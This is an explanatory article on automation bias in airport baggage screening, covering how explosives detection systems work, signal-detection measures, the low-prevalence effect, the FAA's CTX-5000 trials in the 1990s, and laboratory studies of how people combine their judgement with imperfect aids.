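# Automation bias in airport security screening

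## How automated threat detection works and how people err with it

Airport security screening is the inspection of passengers and their baggage for weapons, explosives and other banned items before a flight. A scanner makes an X-ray image of a bag, software marks any area that may show a bomb or a gun, and a human screener decides whether the bag may go on the aircraft. Pilots and doctors use similar aids. In the 1990s, psychologists studying cockpits described automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves and so repeat its errors.

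At a checkpoint, automation bias would lead a screener to pass a bomb because the software raised no alarm, or to treat a harmless bag as dangerous because it did. Screeners also make the opposite error of judging a correct alarm false and letting the bag through. The remedies for these two errors conflict, so it matters which one occurred in a given case. A missed bomb alone does not show this, because the software may have raised no alarm or the screener may have dismissed a correct one.

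### From X-ray image to secondary search

A belt carries the passenger's bag through the X-ray machine. At most airports laptops and other electronics travel in a separate tray, because a bomb inside a laptop is harder to see when the laptop is in a packed bag. The screener searches the image on a monitor and either passes the bag as harmless or sends it to secondary search (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*). In secondary search, a colleague opens the bag or tests it for traces of explosive.

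Trained screeners learn to recognise the parts of a complete bomb, which are a power source, a triggering device, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually with wires between them. A block of explosive by itself is harder to recognise because it often resembles other organic matter on the monitor, according to *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre for aviation security. A terrorist could add the other parts after the checkpoint. Explosives detection systems, which are scanners whose software alarms on material that may be explosive, are most useful for this kind of threat.

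When the system alarms, it draws a red frame around the suspect area. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) compares two procedures, one of which airports then follow. With on-screen alarm resolution, a screener inspects the framed area and sends the bag to secondary search only if they think the alarm is right. With an automated decision, every bag that triggers an alarm goes to secondary search, and screeners may not cancel the alarm based on the image.

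CASRA reports that most countries use the automated decision. This leads to many unnecessary searches, since European machines alarm on roughly 6 to 20 of every 100 bags and nearly all of those bags are harmless. Opening a fifth of the bags at a checkpoint would soon create a very long queue, so some countries let a screener clear alarms from the image. However, the screener can then clear a correct alarm. The automated decision removes that risk, but a screener can still miss a threat in an unflagged bag, because someone must still search the image of each one for guns, knives and any bombs the software missed.

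A conveyor carries checked bags through computed tomography scanners, which combine X-ray views from many angles into a three-dimensional image. Usually, a bag that raises no alarm goes to the aircraft without anyone looking at its image. Operators see only the images that raised an alarm, clear what they can on screen and send the rest for search. They therefore have no chance to catch a bomb that the machine misses, and the human error to worry about is dismissing a correct alarm. Passengers walk through a metal detector or stand in a body scanner, which sends millimetre-wave radio signals at the body and measures the reflections. Software marks any anomaly on a generic outline of a person, and an officer pats down the marked spot.

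### What the software detects

X-rays weaken as they pass through an object, by an amount that depends on its thickness, its density and the atomic number of its elements (the number of protons in the nucleus, which is 6 for carbon and 26 for iron). A single measurement cannot separate these effects, so scanners measure at two energies. Heavy elements absorb low-energy X-rays far more strongly than high-energy ones. The difference is smaller for light elements, so the ratio of the two measurements gives an estimate of average atomic number. Screeners see this estimate as false colour, typically orange for organic material and blue for metal. Density is harder to estimate because it requires some knowledge of thickness. Extra viewing angles help, and computed tomography helps most because it gives a value for each small cell of the bag's volume.

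Common explosives, like food and clothing, consist mainly of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, but most explosives are denser. The software searches for a region whose estimated density and atomic number fall in the range of known explosives and whose mass is large enough to matter. Cheese and chocolate can come close to that range, so they cause false alarms even in a machine that is working as designed.

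Material does not reliably distinguish guns and knives from harmless objects, because the steel of a blade is much like the steel of an umbrella. Software that detects these weapons therefore relies on shape. It learns what a pistol looks like from various sides by training on large sets of labelled X-ray images. The industry calls it automated prohibited item detection (APIDS). It is easy to overlook that an explosives detection system does not respond to guns at all, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that a bag contains none.

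Both kinds of software score how closely something in the bag resembles a threat and sound an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Some harmless goods, such as cheese, score as high as some threats, so a lower threshold catches more bombs but also causes more false alarms. CASRA notes that designers usually prioritize avoiding misses and accept the extra false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

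Four quantities describe how well a detector does, whether the detector is a machine, a person or both together. The hit rate is the share of threats it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of threat-free bags it flags. The positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well it separates threats from harmless items, whatever its threshold:

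d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A machine that flags threats and harmless bags equally often has a d′ of 0.

A machine with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. If it screens 1,000 bags and 30 of them contain a threat (a prevalence of 3%), it flags 24 of those 30 and about 48 of the 970 harmless bags. Only 24 of the roughly 72 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of one third. Of the roughly 928 bags it does not flag, 6, or 0.65%, contain a threat.

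Moving the threshold changes these figures without changing how well the machine tells threats from harmless goods. If the scores of threats and of harmless bags follow normal curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, the same machine could produce any of the following results with the same 1,000 bags.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
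|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 11% | 27 | 111 | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 24 | 48 | 33% |
| High | 56% | 1% | 17 | 10 | 64% |

Prevalence matters even more. With prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F, Bayes' theorem gives

positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

and at one threat per million bags the middle setting produces about 50,000 false alarms for an expected 0.8 of a true one. One alarm in 62,500 is correct. A screener who inspected 1,000 bags every working day would meet a correct alarm about once in 1,250 days. Silence, meanwhile, is wrong for about one bag in 4.75 million. The machine itself is the same as before. At either prevalence its alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by 16, because it flags 80% of threats and 5% of harmless bags. When the starting odds are a million to one against, multiplying them by 16 still leaves a bag that is almost certainly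 harmless.

Screeners learn from experience that they are usually right to dismiss an alarm and to clear a bag that doesn't set one off. At 3% prevalence, a screener who dismisses every alarm is right two times out of three, and one who clears every bag without an alarm is right more than 99 times out of 100. At one threat per million bags, both habits are almost always right. A screener who passed every bag without looking would make more correct decisions than the machine, 97% compared with 95% at the higher prevalence.

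The problem is counting decisions as if all errors were equally bad. When a third of alarms are correct, a secondary search is justified if a missed bomb is more than twice as bad as a needless search, which nobody doubts. When only one alarm in 62,500 is correct, a missed bomb has to be about 62,500 times as bad. That may well still be true, since a bomb could kill everyone on an aircraft and a search takes a few minutes, but a tired screener with a queue waiting can no longer be expected to make that judgement.

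### Compliance and reliance

Dismissing alarms and trusting a machine's silence are separate habits. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called the behaviours behind them compliance and reliance. In baggage screening, compliance is how often a person treats a bag as suspicious when the machine alarms, and reliance is how often a person treats a bag as harmless when it does not. Chavaillaz and colleagues calculate compliance as a percentage of the bags that triggered an alarm and reliance as a percentage of those that did not.

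Such percentages mislead without context. Suppose a screener judges all 1,000 bags correctly. That screener agrees with the machine on 24 of the 72 bags it flagged and 922 of the 928 it did not, so compliance is 33% and reliance is 99%. The screener could have produced these figures without ever looking at the machine's output, though a careless reader might take them as evidence of distrust in its alarms and blind acceptance when it gives none.

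In Meyer's analysis, a rational user's compliance (acting on an alarm) depends only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance (taking no action while the aid is silent) only on how often silence is correct. People don't follow this pattern exactly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a joystick cursor on target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no aid, one had a flawless aid, one had an aid that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, and one had an aid that missed 32 of 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. Misses mainly reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms tracked the target worse even while it was silent, apparently because they were checking the gauge themselves, although this aid never missed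 a failure. Their sensitivity to failures (d′) was 2.04, compared with 3.03 for students with no aid.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found the same lopsided pattern in a task closer to baggage search. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing either a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". When only 75% of the red cues were correct, the students showed no reliance on the green cues, even though 90% of the green cues were correct. When 95% of the red cues were correct, the students did show reliance on the green cues.

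If this carries over to airports, screeners should be less likely to trust a machine when it doesn't sound an alarm if it gives many false alarms, and more likely to if it gives few. That is uncertain, because half the trials in both experiments contained a target, and the students learned after each trial whether they had been right. A screener who passes a bag with a bomb in it does not normally find out at the monitor.

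### Searching for things that are almost never there

Rarity also changes how people search without a machine's help. Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. To find where the extra misses come from, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. But the criterion, the amount of evidence people require before answering "target present", rose by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large shift. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

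The true shift may be smaller than 1.8 because small studies reported bigger effects than large ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Feedback after every trial also enlarged the shift, so laboratory work may overstate what happens where feedback is scarce. But few of the experiments tested prevalence below 1%, and real bombs are far rarer than that. A second mechanism, found through eye tracking, is that searchers look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, and they answer "absent" sooner.

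Airports counter this with threat image projection, which inserts stored images of threats into the images of real bags to test screeners and keep them alert. Huegli and colleagues report that this method and covert tests, in which inspectors carry dummy weapons through the checkpoint, together raise the prevalence of threats that screeners encounter to about 2–4%. CASRA puts the figure for explosives alone at 1–2%. A prevalence of 3% is therefore a fair estimate of what screeners see, while the rate of real terrorist attempts is closer to one per million.

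Planting false threats may help screeners find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing 50 extra displays known to contain a T, each followed by feedback, into the 250 ordinary ones raised the hit rate on the ordinary ones. In a follow-up with two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the planted displays. The eye-tracking data suggested that planted targets steer attention towards things that look like them. Projecting images of pistols may therefore do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar bomb, though results from letter searches may not apply to luggage.

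### Automation bias and the errors that resemble it

The standard account of automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, who treated it as a mental shortcut in which a person follows an automated aid instead of seeking out and weighing the available information. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. An omission error occurs when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when a screener misses a threat because the machine did not flag it. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong directive from the aid without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a screener acts on a false alarm.

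Her first experiment gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flight task with gauges, a map and a moving target. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told these students that the aid could fail but the instruments never did. Out of 100 events, the aid was silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives.

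They let the aid do their checking even though they underestimated how reliable it was. On average, they guessed that it alerted them to about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research that had treated the two separately. In their account, complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and stops monitoring the machine because manual work competes for their attention. Automation bias concerns the decision a person makes after receiving the machine's advice, and it can occur even when that advice is the only thing on the screen. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model of both, based on attention. The two are hard to separate in baggage search, where screeners look and decide within the same few seconds.

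The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alarms, including true ones, after many false ones. It lowers compliance, whereas omission errors come from too much reliance. Huegli and colleagues explain that false alarms cause the cry-wolf effect, while omission errors are more common with machines that rarely miss, because people then have little reason to expect a miss. A screener can make both errors in one shift, dismissing a correct alarm on one bag and trusting the machine when it misses a threat in the next. A screener may also dismiss a correct alarm for other reasons, for example after looking carefully at the framed area and mistaking a threat for a block of cheese. Evidence for the cry-wolf effect therefore has to show that people dismiss more correct alarms when the machine gives more false ones.

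Some threats are hard to see, and people miss them with or without a machine. This ordinary explanation is often the hardest to exclude. If a screener passes a bomb that the machine did not flag, the miss looks like an omission error in the incident report. It would look the same if the screener had searched the image thoroughly without recognising the bomb, or had stopped searching early because bombs are so rare.

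### A test for over-reliance

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by comparing people who use the machine with people who work without it. The comparison shows over-reliance only if people with the machine do worse on the cases it gets wrong than people without it.

Suppose aided screeners find one of the six threats that the machine missed, and unaided screeners of the same skill check the same six bags. If the unaided screeners also find one, the lack of an alarm did no harm and the threats were simply hard to find. If they find four, the lack of an alarm led the aided screeners to miss three threats. Both groups must check the same bags because the bombs a machine misses may also be unusually difficult for people, and a comparison with average bombs would wrongly attribute the effect of that difficulty to the machine. Likewise, the machine's flags caused commission errors only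 if the harmless bags it flagged went to secondary search more often than they would have without the flag.

Skitka's omission result passes this test: students with an aid averaged 2.44 misses, against 0.18 for those without one. Her commission result can't be compared in the same way, because students without an aid had no wrong directives to follow. Few of them would probably have taken the wrong action unprompted, since the instruments were always right, but the experiment did not measure this.

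A medical study has a similar limitation. *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. These figures don't show how much of the gap is harm from the wrong suggestions and how much is help from the right ones, because neither measures radiologists reading alone.

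Wiczorek and colleagues build the unaided baseline into their measures. They estimate each person's criterion c without cues, after an alarm and after an all-clear, where a higher c means more reluctance to answer "threat":

compliance = c(no cues) − c(alarm)

reliance = c(all-clear) − c(no cues)

A value of zero means the cue made no difference. The perfect screener who ignores the machine scores zero on this measure, though the simple percentage puts their reliance at 99%. A nonzero value shows that the cue had some influence, but does not by itself show whether that influence was excessive.

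The opposite failure, rejecting correct alarms, is measured by comparison with the machine working alone. If the machine flags 24 of 30 threats and the screener and machine together catch only 18, the screener has rejected correct alarms. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that a person with an aid usually performs somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone, and typically falls short of the aid alone even when the aid is highly reliable. In the blurred-digit experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, no group reached the d′ it would have had by following the cues and ignoring the picture.

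A machine can be worth using even if people rely on it too much. Skitka's aided students missed far more of the events that the aid did not flag than unaided students did, but they still got more right overall (88.7 events out of 100 against 83.7) because the aid helped with nearly all the others. A screener who shifts some effort away from what a good machine covers well will do slightly worse on its rare errors, which may be reasonable. At an airport, that depends on which threats the machine tends to miss and whether an attacker can find out what they are.

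## The first automated bomb detectors for checked bags

In December 1988 a bomb in a checked suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Investigators suspected a plastic explosive, which has almost no smell and which a bomber can mould to look harmless on an X-ray screen. Airport X-ray machines at the time showed metal but could not pick out plastic explosives. Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, which required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency then in charge of US aviation security, to speed up its research, with the goal of having new detection equipment in place by November 1993.

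The FAA wanted machines that would detect explosives on their own, so that people would need to examine only the bags that triggered an alarm, but it missed the deadline. *Technical Problems Slow Development and Approval of U.S. Airport Explosive Detection Systems* (Lawton, 1994) summarised an audit by the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. By December 1993 the FAA had 14 prototypes and had tested seven in the laboratory, none of which fully met its standards.

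### Thermal neutron analysis

The FAA's first candidate, thermal neutron analysis, predated the Lockerbie bombing. The agency awarded a design contract for it in 1985 and a production contract in 1988. It bought six machines and planned to require US airlines to install more over five years, at an estimated cost of $897 million.

The machine exposes a bag to slow neutrons. When a nitrogen nucleus captures a neutron, it gives off a gamma ray of a characteristic energy, and detectors use these rays to locate regions rich in nitrogen. Many powerful explosives contain a lot of nitrogen, but so do wool and leather, which makes a small bomb hard to distinguish from the clothes around it. In May 1990 a presidential commission objected that the machines could not detect the amount of explosive thought to have destroyed Flight 103 without an unacceptable rate of false alarms.

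The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, surveyed more than a dozen techniques in a report for the FAA, *Detection of Explosives for Commercial Aviation Security* (1993). It found no single technique that combined a high detection rate with few false alarms at an acceptable cost to airports. It also concluded that automation could reduce the human role but not eliminate it, because clearing alarms would still take judgement. Airlines carried over a billion bags a year, so each percentage point in the false alarm rate would mean about 10 million harmless bags to clear.

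### What certification measured

The first machine to pass the FAA's certification test was the CTX-5000, a computed tomography scanner that InVision Technologies sold for about $1 million. The National Research Council's *Bulk Explosives Detection* (1999) lists the test's three requirements: detecting at least a share X of the bombs, raising false alarms on no more than a share Y of harmless bags, and processing 450 bags an hour. X and Y are classified, so the Council gives results as percentages of them.

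The best-documented version is the CTX-5000 SP, which the FAA tested in 1996. According to the National Academies' *Baseline Characteristics of Explosives-Detection Systems Based on X-ray-Computed Tomography*, testers scanned 150 bags containing bombs made with six types of explosive, each in four orientations, for a total of 600 trials. They measured false alarms on a separate set of 1,000 bags. The National Academies' *Comparison of Pulsed Fast Neutron Transmission Spectroscopy and FAA-Certified Explosives-Detection Systems* reports that one machine handled only about 225 bags an hour, so meeting the speed requirement took two machines.

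The FAA ran these tests without an operator. It timed a continuous flow of bags and allowed no time for anyone to look into an alarm. It counted an alarm as a detection whenever the bag held a bomb, even if a harmless object had set it off. The harmless bags also lacked many things that passengers pack, such as food and liquids. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Architectures* (1999) pointed out that a future scanner could pass this test and still produce images too coarse for an operator to use in judging an alarm.

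### The airport tests

In 1995 the FAA began a trial with two machines at Atlanta and one each at San Francisco and Manila. The trial included four open tests, which staff knew about, and one blind test. The false alarm rate was measured on ordinary passengers' bags. The National Research Council published figures from the open tests at San Francisco, which used a sample of 131.

| | Detection, as % of the required rate X | False alarms, as % of the permitted rate Y |
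|---|---|---|
| Machine alone, laboratory | 106 | 90 |
| Machine alone, San Francisco | 102 | 150 |
| Machine and operator, San Francisco | 89 | 5 |

The machine detected bombs about as well at the airport as in the laboratory. But when an operator resolved its alarms, detection fell below the standard the machine had met alone.

A formula from Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, written for the FAA, isolates the operator's part:

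operator hit rate = (hit rate of machine and operator) / (hit rate of machine alone) = 0.89X / 1.02X ≈ 0.87

The classified X drops out. The same division for false alarms gives 0.05Y / 1.50Y, or about 0.03. Operators therefore cancelled about one in eight correct alarms and 29 in 30 false ones. The sample is small, so even if the machine alarmed on all 131 test bags, the true share of correct alarms cancelled could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 18%.

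These operators were good at telling correct alarms from false ones, with hit and false alarm rates that correspond to a d′ of about 3.0. On the usual assumption of normal curves of equal width, equally skilled but more cautious operators could have cancelled one correct alarm in 20 instead of one in eight, but they would have sent about 9% of the false alarms to search instead of 3%.

The early operators thus overruled correct alarms rather than deferring to the machine. An operator who always agreed with the machine would have caught more bombs but made 30 times as many needless searches. Some loss of detection was unavoidable because operators saw only the bags that had raised an alarm, so their mistakes about bombs could only lower detection. For the same reason, the trial could not have revealed omission errors. It also does not establish a cry-wolf effect, since it did not compare different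 rates of false alarms.

If the airport testers counted alarms as the laboratory did, some of the machine's "detections" may have been alarms on harmless objects in bags that also contained a bomb. An operator who cleared such an alarm would have correctly judged the object harmless but missed the bomb. The Council recommended that the FAA record whether alarms marked the explosive itself.

Operators also tended to lower detection in blind tests at San Francisco and Atlanta, though the Council gives no figures for them. Government auditors described the same problem. Stefani (1998), in *Aviation Security*, told Congress that in FAA tests operators could clear a bag even after the equipment had correctly identified a threat. Mead (2001), in *Deployment and Use of Security Technology*, recalled a 1999 audit in which operators failed to look for or identify the threat "in a significant number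 of cases". These statements may rest partly on the same FAA tests, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

It is unclear how far the machine's false alarm rate exceeded the standard. The National Research Council wrote that the rate at San Francisco was 113 to 150 percent higher than the standard. But its table gives 150 percent *of* the standard, and it later mentions a 50 percent increase, so the rate was probably 13 to 50 percent higher. The council also reported rates 125 to 250 percent above the permitted maximum for January to April 1998, and may have made the same mistake there. Stefani found rates up to 169 percent higher than the standard, or 2.7 times the standard if that wording is exact. A likely cause of the extra false alarms is that the certification bags lacked food and liquids.

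In the first open test, operators took an average of 50 seconds to resolve an alarm, which would allow one operator to handle 72 alarms an hour. They were faster in later tests, but alarm resolution still limited how many bags the system could process. The highest field rate the National Academies cite, including alarm resolution, is 111 bags an hour, about half of what the machine could scan.

X and Y remain classified, as do the machine's actual detection and false alarm rates. The published percentages give the share of correct alarms that operators cancelled, but not the share of bombs that got through or the number of false alarms an operator faced in a shift.

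### How a true alarm gets cancelled

When the CTX-5000 raises an alarm, the operator sees an X-ray image of the bag, a set of tomographic slices, an outline around the suspect region, and figures such as the region's density and mass. The operator can view the region from other angles or order more scans before marking the bag "cleared" or "suspect". Only suspect bags go to secondary search. The National Research Council panel observed that operators resolved more than 30 times as many alarms on the screen as by opening bags.

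A bomb can get through because the software responds to material, while the operator, who makes the final decision, considers whether the object looks like a bomb. Cormier and Fobes noted that terrorists can mould plastic explosives into sheets that resemble books or radios. If the software outlines such a sheet because its density and mass fit an explosive, the operator may see a flat rectangle, remember many alarms that turned out to be books, and clear the bag.

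An operator can also miss a bomb after judging the outlined object correctly. The National Research Council's *Human Factors* (1999) warned that a terrorist might pack something known to cause false alarms to draw attention away from a smaller bomb in the same bag. Operators therefore have to search the rest of the image even when they are sure the alarm is false, and people are unreliable at that kind of search.

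Cormier and Fobes expected operators to get worse with time on the job, for two reasons. Without practice, people can still recognise patterns fairly well, but they forget the steps of a complicated procedure, and an operator who never meets a real bomb gets no practice at confirming one. Also, nearly every bag the operator calls suspect turns out to be harmless, and the false alarm often has some unpleasant consequence, so the operator becomes less willing to call the next one. Cormier and Fobes based this prediction on the psychology of training and vigilance; their document is a test plan and contains no results.

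### The operator's job

The Council's 1999 analysis attributed cancelled alarms mainly to how airports trained and managed their operators. Training on the CTX-5000 usually took one or two weeks. Annual turnover exceeded 100 percent in many places, so many operators left soon after learning the work. Operators had low pay, awkward hours, and little control over their work or support from supervisors. Clearing an alarmed bag could be a difficult and emotionally charged decision, and *Human Factors* argued that operators needed managers to back them when they followed the procedure and held up a bag. It also questioned the display, since nobody had established that an image with a highlighted region was the best way to help operators resolve alarms.

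Time pressure was another suspected cause, but it cannot have been constant. Stefani found that 10 of 11 machines were screening fewer than 200 bags a day, which was fewer than a machine could scan in an hour. At the time, airlines had to screen only the bags of passengers whom a profiling system had selected. The Council feared that operators with so little to do would lose their skills. The operators also got little feedback on their mistakes.

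The Council used an invented example to show how much depended on the operator. Of 100 test bombs, the profiling system misses 5 and the machine misses another 5, leaving 90 that set off an alarm. If operators confirm only 60 percent of those alarms, they clear the other 36 bombs, and 46 get through in all. Raising the operators to 80 percent would cut the total to 28, whereas a machine that missed nothing would cut it only to 43. The assumed 60 percent is much lower than the 87 percent implied by the San Francisco tests. But even at 87 percent, operators would clear 11 or 12 bombs, more than the 10 that the profiling system and the machine miss together.

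The Council therefore recommended that the FAA require the operator and machine, as a combined system, to meet a set detection rate, false alarm rate and speed, and that it consider certifying individual operators. The Council also wanted investigators to find out the cause each time an operator wrongly cleared an alarm. The operator might have mistaken the material for something familiar, failed to call up an extra view, or given in to pressure from passengers or managers, and more training would not fix all of these.

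### Threat image projection on the CTX-5000

The FAA already had a plan for giving operators practice and measuring their performance. In 1996 Cormier and Fobes described how the agency would test threat image projection on the CTX-5000. The software would insert images of bags with alarms and tell the operator after each decision whether the bag had contained a bomb. About 80 percent of the inserted bags would contain one, and the rest would be false alarms.

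The plan called for a pilot with four San Francisco screeners, starting at one inserted image per 75 bags and then lowering the rate to see whether performance held up. A second stage would test 10 to 15 newly trained screeners on 15 true and 15 false alarms before and after two weeks of image projection. The standard for each class of alarm was low, requiring only that screeners confirm true alarms more often than false ones.

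By 1999 the FAA had installed projection on the successor model, the CTX-5500, with almost no instructions for using it. *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (Stefani, 1999) found that operators at two airports had obtained restricted passwords that let them switch the program off or change its settings. At one airport, they had changed the rate from one test image per 50 bags, at irregular intervals, to one on every third bag, so they knew when the next test was due. Stefani advised the FAA not to rely on the program's data until proper controls had been working for some time.

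## Laboratory experiments with imperfect aids in luggage screening

In a laboratory, psychologists can have people screen luggage without an automated aid, and can show them bags that the aid has wrongly passed. The published airport trials of the 1990s did neither. In the standard experiment, volunteers look at X-ray images of luggage and press one key if they see a knife and another if they do not. Either each volunteer judges some images alone and others with advice from the aid, or one group works alone and another has the aid. The aid is usually a script, so the experimenter decides which bags it gets wrong.

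Researchers describe an imperfect aid by its reliability, the share of all images on which its advice is correct. They mostly use knives and guns as targets because students know what these look like. In most experiments, about half the bags contain a target.

In an early experiment, reported in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003) tested 45 younger and 45 older adults. Some had an aid that flagged 90% of threats and 25% of harmless bags, and the rest worked alone. The aid improved sensitivity only among the younger adults. The older adults apparently made less use of its advice, although both age groups thought it about equally reliable. Whether the advice came before or after the image made little difference.

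The same four researchers studied the question again in *Age and automation interact to influence performance* (Wiegmann, McCarley and colleagues, 2006). According to the summary in Liechty (2019), *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, people detected threats better with an aid than without one, and did best when the aid highlighted a suspect area instead of displaying a text message to stop or pass the bag.

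Liechty's own experiments suggest why. Sixty people looked for knives in images that stayed on the screen for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. She fitted each person's sensitivity to a curve that rises with viewing time t:

d′(t) = A(1 − e^(−(t − I)/R)) for t greater than I

Here, I is the delay before performance rises above chance, R sets how slowly it then improves, and A is the ceiling it approaches. Highlighting an area of the image with 90% reliability raised the ceiling but did not shorten the time people took to approach it. Liechty suggests that the highlighting let people double-check one small area. Equally reliable text advice helped less, and neither aid helped when reliability fell to 60%.

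### Combining two imperfect judgements

To judge how well people used an aid, researchers need to know how much a perfect user would have gained from it, because people can do better with an aid than alone and still use it poorly.

Take a person with a d′ of 2.0 and an aid with a d′ of 3.0, and suppose that half the bags hold a knife. If both are equally prone to misses and false alarms, the person is right about 84% of the time and the aid about 93%. Each judgement starts as a score for how strongly the bag seems to contain a knife. Measured in standard deviations, the person's score averages +1 for bags with a knife and −1 for harmless bags, while the aid's averages +1.5 and −1.5. If the two make their errors independently, the evidence adds up as follows:

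log odds of a knife = 2 × (person's score) + 3 × (aid's score)

This is optimal weighting, in which each score counts in proportion to the d′ behind it. Suppose the person has a fairly strong impression of a knife, with a score of 1.2, and the aid's score is −0.4, which slightly favours "harmless". The weighted sum is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, which means odds of about 3 to 1 that there is a knife, so the person should overrule the aid. If the aid's score were −1.5, the sum would be −2.1, or odds of 8 to 1 against a knife, and the person should defer to the aid.

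The same weights give the sensitivity of the pair. The weighted sum is higher for knife bags than for harmless ones by 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 on average, and its standard deviation is √(2² + 3²) = √13. Dividing one by the other gives a d′ of √13, or 3.6. In general,

ideal d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

In the example, the ideal pair is wrong on about 4% of bags, compared with 16% for the person alone and 7% for the aid alone.

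Many aids give only a yes or a no, which discards information about the strength of the evidence. An all-clear from this aid then lowers the log odds by 2.64, however strong or weak the evidence behind it. The person with the score of 1.2 would have a sum of 2.4 − 2.64 = −0.24 and should narrowly pass a bag that they would have stopped using the full scores.

The best way to use yes-or-no advice is to require less evidence before reporting a threat after an alarm, and more after an all-clear. Under the formulas in the online supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, this method gives the pair in the example a d′ of about 3.3, which is still better than the aid alone.

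### How far short people fall

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people with this ideal and with six simpler rules. Participants judged coloured images rather than luggage. They decided whether each image had more orange or more blue pixels, a split of 52 to 48, and imagined they were sorting mineral samples. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that had a d′ of 3. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether they had been right.

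The researchers first measure a person's d′ without the aid. They then calculate the d′ that the person and the aid would achieve together under each rule, and subtract from it the d′ that the person actually achieved with the aid. The table applies the rules to the example above and gives the average differences for the 108 people whose results Bartlett and McCarley analysed across three experiments. "Yes" means a knife in the example and orange in the dot task.

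| Rule | d′ in the example | Prediction minus actual d′ in the dot task |
|---|---|---|
| Weight both scores optimally | 3.6 | +1.00 |
| Weight both scores equally | 3.5 | +0.92 |
| Make the best use of yes-or-no advice | 3.3 | +0.69 |
| Answer "yes" if either says yes | 3.1 | +0.46 |
| Always follow the more sensitive of the two | 3.0 | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.9 | +0.11 |
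| Toss a coin in every disagreement | 2.4 | −0.27 |

The aid raised people's sensitivity (d′) by 0.54 on average. Optimally weighting the aid's advice and their own judgment would have raised it by about 1.54, so they obtained roughly a third of the possible benefit. They also did worse than if they had always followed the more sensitive of the two, which was normally the aid.

Equal weighting would have done almost as well as optimal weighting, and it requires no knowledge of whether the person or the aid is more accurate. Optimal weighting is therefore a fairer standard than it may seem, even though nobody does such calculations for each image. In two of the three experiments, the aid displayed its score along with its answer, but this helped people no more than the answer alone. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation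 Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley tried other ways of presenting the advice. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, reports that people remained highly inefficient with all of them, including confidence ratings and verbal descriptions.

People seem to have adjusted the amount of evidence they required (their criterion) in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Their average criterion was −0.54 after one answer from the aid, when the best value was −1.19, and 0.60 after the other, when the best value was 1.19. The closest match in the table is following the aid in 93% of disagreements, but people probably did not use that rule, because they sided with the aid much less often than that.

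Another model fitted equally well. In this model, each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they are of their own answer. That share can be anything from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first account because it describes a tendency people have in common, and because people also adjust their criterion too little in other detection tasks.

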